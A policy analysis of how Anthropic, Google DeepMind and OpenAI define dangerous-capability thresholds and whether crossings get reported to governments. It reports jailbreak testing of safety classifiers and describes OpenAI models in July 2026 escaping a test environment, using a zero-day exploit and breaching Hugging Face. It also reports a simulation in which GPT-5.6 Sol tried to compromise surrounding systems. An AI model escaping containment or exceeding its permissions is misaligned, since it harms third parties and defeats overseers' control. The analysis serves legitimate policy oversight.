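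A model that crossed CBRN-3 required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. The deployment part of the standard covers misuse by people with access to the model, and the security part covers theft of the model's weights. All of Anthropic's earlier models had operated under the weaker ASL-2 Standard.

The main deployment measure is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor what users type and what the main model produces, and block harmful exchanges as they happen. Anthropic initially limited them to biological weapons. Slower monitoring looks for harmful exchanges the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to report "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past the protections across many questions, and retrains the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

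For security, Anthropic limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. The standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not a state programme that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not greatly increase what such a state could already do. A week or two before first applying the standard, it also changed it to no longer cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, because it thought a jailbreak was a more likely route to biological misuse than an employee stealing the model.

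If a model needed these safeguards and they were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do this, it promised to withdraw the model, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. It also promised to pause training any comparable or more capable model until the security standard was in place.

### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary designation

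Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but it had improved on tasks that stood in for parts of weapons development. Anthropic then decided that its next most advanced model would have stronger protections whether or not tests showed it needed them. The company wanted the protections ready before they were necessary and expected to need practice in running them.

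In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It gave several pieces of evidence:

- Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses.
- It behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts.
- It was better at using tools and at working through tasks with many steps.
- Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

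Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside it, showed more modest gains and stayed under ASL-2.

Most of this evidence compares one Claude model to another, whereas the CBRN-3 threshold compares a person with the model to a person with the internet of 2023. Opus 4's big improvement over Sonnet 3.7 shows that much of the safety margin had gone, but does not show that Opus 4 could take a novice all the way to a weapon. Anthropic did not claim that it could. Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required", was still evaluating the question, and might return to ASL-2 if the answer was no. It did conclude that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 Standard.

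This designation was precautionary and, on the evidence, sensible. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, the stronger protections used some extra computation and wrongly blocked some legitimate requests. But if it was above the threshold and Anthropic had waited for proof, Anthropic would have been selling the public a model that could help make biological weapons, with only the weaker protections in place.

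Anthropic chose the stronger protections before it had tested the finished model, so the date of that decision is weak evidence of when it learned of the capability. A law that required developers to report first crossings would have to count the reporting deadline from when the company concluded that it could not show the model to be below the threshold. Because the finding was provisional, officials would also need to know that it was precautionary, and the company would need a way to update or withdraw the report after further tests.

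Ortega's rule would probably not have applied to Opus 4, because it covers only models already in public use and Anthropic had its doubts before release. Anthropic also never assured the public that the model was safely below CBRN-3.

The release was still a good time for outside scrutiny because the safeguards were new. Anthropic said that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". Before launch, outside researchers and other testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified fixes for them.

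Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic handled a similar uncertainty differently. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as the policy would have required after a crossing. If a precautionary declaration counts, a rule that applied only to declared crossings would have covered Opus 4 but not Opus 4.6, mostly because of how Anthropic chose to describe its doubts about each model.

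### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed what the company commits to do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Earlier versions opened with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so the company would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 drops this promise.

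Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved some harder measures, such as security that could stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, into the industry recommendations.

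Williams and Freund (2026) point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could already relax its safeguards if a rival neglected its own. They were critical of the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it might not keep. They still thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

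They also argue that a pause would have been a credible public signal that the company thought the danger was serious. A document in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and then explains why it is going ahead anyway would not get the same reaction. Without a pause, outsiders have one less way to learn that a threshold crossing was serious, so they depend more on what the company chooses to write.

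Version 3.0 keeps some promises to delay. For instance, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic defines "highly capable" by the ability to automate research, mainly AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological-weapons threshold would not trigger this promise. Anthropic could still pause in such a case, as it made explicit in April 2026, but it has not promised to.

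In return, Anthropic discloses more under the new policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Every three to six months, it now publishes a "Risk Report" on all its public models, in which it states whether it believes they have crossed the relevant thresholds and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. As Williams and Freund note, the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

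### CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3.0 also replaced CBRN-3 and the level above it, CBRN-4, with two new thresholds that no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these weapons unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though the company did not explain the change in the policy.

The lower threshold, which Anthropic's 2026 system cards call CB-1, covers "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons. It keeps most of the wording of CBRN-3, including the reference to people with basic technical backgrounds, but adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for models at this level, so the company may not have to change anything when a new model reaches CB-1.

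The higher threshold, CB-2, covers "novel" weapons. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It would also identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen, develop recommendations for detecting and responding to one, and share these with policymakers. The definition has changed quickly, as the table shows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the most recent wording, which dates from May 2026.

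| Policy version | Who receives the help | What the model can do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025), "CBRN-4" | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially raise their ability to develop weapons | Not specified |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significantly help them to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
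| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replace a rare specialist from design through to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May 2026 change made the threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. It is harder because a model must now "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise". A model that gives an expert team valuable help with several steps of an extremely destructive weapon, but cannot replace the specialist the team lacks, would cross the February threshold but not the current one. It is easier because the weapon no longer has to cause far more damage than COVID-19. A model that can fully replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the current threshold.

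The newer wording is easier to reason about because testers can ask whether a team with the model does as well as a team with a leading expert, whereas "significantly help" could mean almost anything. Anthropic adds that it means a pool of perhaps a few hundred such experts, and that the comparison is to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It says the revision follows the real threat more closely, which seems fair. But waiting until a model can replace an expert from start to finish means raising the alarm late. A model could give a capable team a great deal of dangerous help without fully replacing an expert, and so without crossing CB-2. If officials need time to prepare, they would want to hear about such a model too.

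The changes also make crossings hard to compare over time. If Anthropic had reported a novel-weapons crossing in each of the three periods, each report would have described a different ability. A government register of crossings would need to record the threshold's name and its exact wording at the time.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, traces the company's framework from its first version in May 2024, when Google DeepMind became the third frontier AI company to adopt such a framework. The first public sign that a Gemini model might be nearing a CBRN threshold came on 1 August 2025, when the company published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). A model card is much the same as a system card, and this one covers a version of Gemini that takes longer to reason through hard problems.

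The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Google carried out a detailed safety review of Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. The review found that the model may have reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1.

The finding is only that Deep Think may have reached an alert threshold, which signals that a Critical Capability Level (CCL) could be near. The Decoder wrote that the model had crossed "a critical threshold", but an alert threshold is not a CCL. Anthropic went further in practice with Opus 4, treating it as having crossed the capability threshold itself.

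Still, it would be very useful for officials to hear about an alert. An alert threshold could serve as the reporting level below the danger level argued for in the last section, and nobody would have to design a new test. The main drawback is that some models will set off an alert and turn out to be well below the CCL, so a notice would have to make clear that it was only a warning.

Google has not always published its results promptly. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later no card had appeared. Google DeepMind later reported that 2.5 Pro was below the CCL, but until then members of the public could already use the model and had no way to know this. Fortune noted that OpenAI had also released Deep Research weeks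 before publishing its system card. A duty to report a crossing within a fixed time would apply regardless of when a company finished its launch documents.

Google DeepMind's later publications are more systematic. In November 2025, the company released a separate document on dangerous capabilities, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. The framework then covered CBRN information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and included an exploratory approach to models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

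Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, then added "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit alongside the CCLs in certain domains. When it introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, and that its full assessments end in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. A Gemini model can therefore pass through several stages of concern inside the company, and outsiders could reasonably want to hear about the earlier stages as well as the last.

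### What the companies promised to tell governments

Both companies have made voluntary promises to inform a government. The conditions attached to them matter a great deal.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to tell a relevant part of the US government about any model that "requires stronger protections" than ASL-2. The promise applied whether or not the safeguards worked and whether or not anyone had misused the model. If Anthropic did not release such a model publicly, for example because it kept the model for its own use, it expected that it would probably share its evaluation results with the US government instead.

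The promise set no deadline and did not specify what the notice should contain. A single sentence sent months after release would have satisfied it, even if it left out the test results and the threshold involved. The promise also applied only where a threshold existed. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a capability it was still investigating and had set no threshold for them, so a model with dangerous new hacking abilities might have triggered no notice.

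The word "requires" is also ambiguous, as Opus 4 shows. In the policy's glossary, the ASL-3 Standard is "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". By this definition, Opus 4 required ASL-3 because Anthropic could not rule out the need for it, so the company owed the government a notice. But in its report on the model, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the standard was required. On that reading, it owed no notice until it had finished its tests. The broader reading fits the policy's purpose better, since Anthropic had committed to treating such a model as though it had crossed the threshold. A law could avoid the ambiguity by stating that precautionary designations also require notice.

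Versions 3.0 and 3.4 have no equivalent clause, so Anthropic no longer voluntarily commits to notifying the government directly. It plans to share threat pathways and recommendations with policymakers once a model reaches CB-2. This would give them useful information about the danger, but the plan does not commit Anthropic to telling them that a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate documents, so it may have reporting duties that the policy does not mention.

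The Risk Reports fill only part of the gap. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis of that model, but officials will see it no earlier than the public does. If a dangerous ability is discovered after release, officials may have to wait for the next Risk Report to learn of it. Reports can be six months apart, and each need only cover the period up to 30 days before publication. If staff discovered a dangerous ability the day after this cut-off, the first report that had to include it might appear about seven months later.

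Anthropic promises even less about models that it uses only internally. Under version 3.0, the company had 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, including risks from chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, it had narrowed the promise to risks from automated research and from models that might act against their developers' intentions. An internal model could now cross CB-2 without triggering any promise to publish, unless it also raised one of those risks. Thieves could still take the model's weights, and a government might want to know that it exists, though Anthropic may think biological misuse unlikely when only its own staff can use the model.

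Google DeepMind's promise works in a different way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that assesses AI companies' safety practices, quotes the clause from version 3.0 of the company's framework. When a model reaches a CCL, the company "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities, but only if the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public as a whole and sharing the information would make frontier AI safer. A report therefore depends on a series of conditions:

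1. The model has reached a CCL, and not merely an alert threshold.
2. The company's safeguards have not dealt with the risk.
3. The remaining risk is material and affects public safety as a whole.
4. The company believes that sharing the information would help.

Google DeepMind judges whether each condition holds, and even if they all do, it has said only that it aims to share information. As reported, Deep Think would not have met the first condition. A model that clearly reached the CCL would not meet the second if the company had good safeguards. Because Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before models reach a CCL, its models could cross CCLs repeatedly without the company ever having anything to report under this clause.

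There is some logic to this. If safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, the public is in no immediate danger, and a report might only alarm people. But the clause lets the company alone judge whether its safeguards work, which an outside body would want to check. It also gives officials very little time to respond, because they would hear about the capability only after the safeguards had fallen short, rather than as soon as a model reached the threshold.

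The table applies the promises to four situations.

| Situation | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind's clause, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sets off an early warning but is probably below the threshold | Notice only if the company can no longer show that the model is far enough below | No promised notice | No promised notice |
| The company cannot rule out a crossing and adds safeguards | Notice, on the broader reading of "requires" | No promised notice | No promised notice |
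| The model has clearly crossed, and the safeguards work | Notice | No promised notice | No promised notice |
| The model has clearly crossed, and the safeguards do not work | Notice | No promised notice | The company aims to share information if the risk is material and sharing would help |

Few other companies had promised even this much in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no commitment by OpenAI, Meta or xAI to notify governments. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute in a survey that it had set up contacts with government agencies and a 24-hour communication protocol for particular kinds of risk. This shows that the company had a way to report findings, but not which findings it would report.

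Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also signed an agreement to share three kinds of information with one another: weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm to society. The third kind could cover a model first crossing a threshold, whether or not safeguards had failed. It could even cover an alert like the one for Deep Think, if the company thought the capability concerning enough.

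As the Institute describes it, however, the agreement is between companies, so a member could tell its rivals about a new biological capability without telling any government. The Institute also found it unclear how the agreement works in practice, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a capability of concern, how quickly members must tell each other about one, or whether any member has done so. It found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other companies.

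## OpenAI's cybersecurity levels, from High to Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI told the public that a model it had not yet released might have crossed the company's most serious cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed their 2025 biological-weapons findings only when they released the models. OpenAI had made no general promise to notify governments of crossings, but its posts and system cards are detailed enough to reconstruct much of what it knew and when. They also show that a single crossing can have several dates.

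### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at Critical could open a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

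The cybersecurity thresholds refer to exploits, which are ways of using a software flaw to attack a system. A "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
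| Before release | Strong enough safeguards against misuse | Strong enough safeguards for the greater risk |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model if the company uses it internally on a large scale | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

At High, most of the requirements take effect when OpenAI releases the model or uses it widely inside the company. At Critical, they take effect during development, when outsiders usually know least about the model.

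The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the right safeguards. Writing down a standard would not be enough, even though "specified" could mean only that, because OpenAI also says in the framework that a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Who decides

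OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as tests by outside experts. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

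The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. Company leadership appoints the group's members and can act without its participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. As at Anthropic, nobody outside the company has to agree to the decision.

OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for "major deployments", although it may redact or summarise them. The promise does not clearly cover a model that OpenAI keeps for its own use, even one that reaches the Critical level.

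### OpenAI's first crossings

The table gives the main public steps from July 2025 to September 2026.

| Date | Event | Precautionary? | What OpenAI restricted or paused | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent treated as High in biology | Yes | Monitors blocked dangerous exchanges | System card |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High in cybersecurity | Yes | Monitoring, with identity checks for frequent high-risk users | System card, blog post and a post on X; government testers had early access |
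| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra | Yes | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Blog post |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra named Critical | No | Some smaller experimental training runs remained on hold | Blog post |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra released | No | Advanced cybersecurity uses | Safety overview and system card |

ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, was the first model OpenAI released at the High level in any area. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the High-level safeguards as a precaution. It had warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the threshold.

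OpenAI then gave later models the same designation. For GPT-5, it did so on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, and it reused the safeguards when it released a coding version. A law that counted each model separately would have required a report for each.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

OpenAI expected a model to reach High in cybersecurity well before it declared that one had. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to be below High but expected a later model to reach that level soon. In December, it said it was preparing as though each new model could reach High. It judged its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High too.

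GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the company's indicative thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests:

- In Capture the Flag, models solve hacking puzzles of professional difficulty. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.
- In CVE-Bench, models attack web applications with real flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
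- In Cyber Range, models carry out attacks with many steps on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was the test associated with consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so a gap of three percentage points is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI also considered other evidence, and the improvement on Cyber Range was much larger. Still, a small change in one score may have helped determine which model counted as the first to reach High.

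Passing all three tests did not prove that the model had reached High, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had a higher success rate than its predecessor on simulated network attacks (86% compared with 68%) but was slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws. It solved none of the challenges in another Irregular test, which involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI therefore said only that it could not rule out High.

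OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Customers who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in one of the monitors and found six complete ones. OpenAI planned to fix them but did not think they should delay the launch.

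Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, had early access to the model. The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. CAISI used the model to find new software bugs so that developers could fix them, which is the kind of head start that supporters of early reporting want. But OpenAI had also given both bodies early access to previous models, so giving them access did not amount to notifying them that this model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did not say in the system card when the access began or whether it had told the testers about the High designation.

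The public learned of the first High rating on launch day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rating on X and that the company explained its precautionary approach in a blog post.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law with latest model release*). The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

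The disagreement is about safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI's framework requires them when the company uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it.

OpenAI answered in the system card that the safeguards are needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It acknowledged that the framework was "ambiguous" and promised clearer wording in future versions.

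The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards next to it has no such condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is at High in any tracked area. It is unclear whether this applies to every High model or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI's interpretation is possible, since the safeguards are meant for a danger that autonomy makes worse, but the Midas Project's fits the list of requirements better.

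Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model had not shown this, but admitted that it lacked robust tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Some evidence in OpenAI's own system card supports that objection. CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested better autonomy over long tasks.

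Because OpenAI could not rule out High cybersecurity capability, it acted as though the model had it. It did not do the same for long-range autonomy, although its tests for that were weaker. This mattered in practice because OpenAI also wrote that its internal monitoring worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

According to Nolan, a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's claim is an allegation, and OpenAI may have a good defence in the ambiguity of its own document. But such a defence gives companies a reason to leave their frameworks ambiguous, even when those frameworks have legal force. A law that relies on company thresholds should require developers to define their terms before they test a model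 against them. OpenAI published its clarification on the day it released the model.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Critics argued that OpenAI had reached Critical before it mentioned Astra. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, used a zero-day exploit to reach the internet, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said this appeared to meet the Critical definition.

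Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought so too, but he pointed out that the definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones in this attack may not have included the most severe, such as an exploit that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were at Critical. It later wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

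The Hugging Face attack would count as an incident under almost any definition, because the models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that Astra took no part in the attack. A law limited to harmful events would therefore have covered the model OpenAI rated High but not Astra, which it rated Critical.

That post appeared on 7 August. OpenAI had concluded "last night", based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's uses as an agent, including in training and tests. It also said it "will work with" government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. That statement shows that OpenAI intended to involve officials, but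 not whether it had already told them about the results.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. If monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

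It is hard to tell how much of this slowdown was due to the possible crossing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face attack. The pause on insecure Astra work and the extra monitoring are more clearly linked to the finding about Astra.

OpenAI continued smaller-scale development under stricter controls and restarted the large training run on 28 August. Whether this complied with the framework's rule to halt depends partly on when OpenAI had "specified" suitable safeguards, and partly on whether the rule applies to a model that might be at Critical or only to one that definitely is. Under the framework, even models forecast to reach Critical need additional safeguards during development, but OpenAI attached the word "halt" to the threshold itself. As in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, more than one reading is possible.

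### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and no longer described the designation as precautionary. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two zero-day flaws it discovered during the test.

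Experts also examined how Astra performed against well-defended software. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when someone opened a web page. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. This second kind of attack is close to the severe class of exploit that Johnston had thought might be missing from the Hugging Face case.

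This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, because Astra produced working attacks on new flaws. The published examples do not quite match the definition of Critical, which refers to "many" critical systems. Besides the V8 tests, OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. It may have had other evidence that was unsafe to publish. In any case, it would be unwise to wait for a model to defeat a long list of critical systems before calling it Critical.

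As evidence about the safeguards, OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. These results concern what a model is inclined to do, so they can support releasing it but don't lower its capability level. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release.

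### The limited release

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which the company called its most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI mainly restricted what people could do with it. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could use Astra to review code for security problems but not to create exploits. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to advanced cybersecurity functions first, then extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

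Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also mistake ordinary users' legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even if the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

At least one public database listed the launch as a safety event. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, drawn from news coverage. An AI-generated explanation gives the model's hacking abilities as part of the reason for the listing, and the OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views. The entry dates from the day of release, nearly four weeks after OpenAI first announced its doubts. A database that relies on news coverage can record only what a developer has made public.

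### Four possible dates for a crossing

A law that sets a reporting deadline has to specify when the reporting period starts. It could start when the capability first exists, or when the developer suspects, confirms, or announces it. OpenAI's record gives only some of these dates.

| | ChatGPT agent, High in biology | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Astra, Critical in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
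| Existed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Suspected | Exact date unknown | Exact date unknown | 6 or 7 August 2026, with worrying results in the days before |
| Confirmed | Not confirmed at launch | Not confirmed at launch | Between 18 August and 1 September 2026 |
| Announced | July 2025 | 5 February 2026 | Suspicion on 7 August 2026, confirmation on 1 September |

The date the capability first existed matters most for judging how long people were exposed to a risk, but developers usually cannot determine it. OpenAI regards any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. According to OpenAI, staff were already using early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help develop later ones, so a dangerous ability could have been in use inside the company before launch. There is no record of whether those versions would have passed the three tests. A reporting deadline that ran from the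 date the capability first existed could expire before anyone knew there was something to report.

Confirmation is easier to date, but it may come late or never. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that it was at High, so a rule that made reporting depend on such evidence would have required no report at launch. For Astra, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August. If it confirmed the crossing just before its announcement on 1 September, officials relying on confirmation would have lost about three and a half weeks to prepare.

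An announcement is public, so it is easy to verify, but the developer chooses when to make it. A reporting deadline that began with the announcement would put no pressure on a company that stayed silent. It would also be of little use to officials, who could read the announcement themselves.

Suspicion is the best starting point for a reporting deadline, provided that the law defines it. One test result may worry an engineer long before the Safety Advisory Group meets. OpenAI has even given two official dates for its conclusion about Astra, the night of 6 August in its first post and 7 August later. The difference hardly matters for a one-week deadline, but it could use up most of the 24 hours that Ortega proposes.

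A more precise rule could be based on OpenAI's indicative thresholds. The reporting period could start when a model passes scores the developer chose in advance, or when the people responsible conclude that they cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold, whichever comes first. Test logs would show when the model passed those scores, and the second condition would cover evidence from outside the tests, such as the Hugging Face attack.

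## Why California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not count a crossing as an incident

California nearly required developers to report first crossings. In July 2025, the senator behind SB 53, the state's bill on frontier AI, agreed to an amendment that would have given developers 15 days to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of their own capability thresholds. The bill no longer contained that clause by September. The law California passed, like the rules in New York, Illinois and the EU, ties incident reporting mainly to harm. Officials usually learn about a dangerous capability only when the developer releases the model or sends its next periodic summary.

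### The clause that California dropped

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener used SB 53 to turn many of their recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill at that stage and the amendments that Wiener had accepted.

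The committee thought the bill focused too much on how developers test their models and too little on what the models can do. It cited two examples from the experts' report. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a version released within months might reach the critical level. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Readers could learn from both statements how close the companies' models were to requiring stronger safeguards, which they could not have learned from a description of test procedures.

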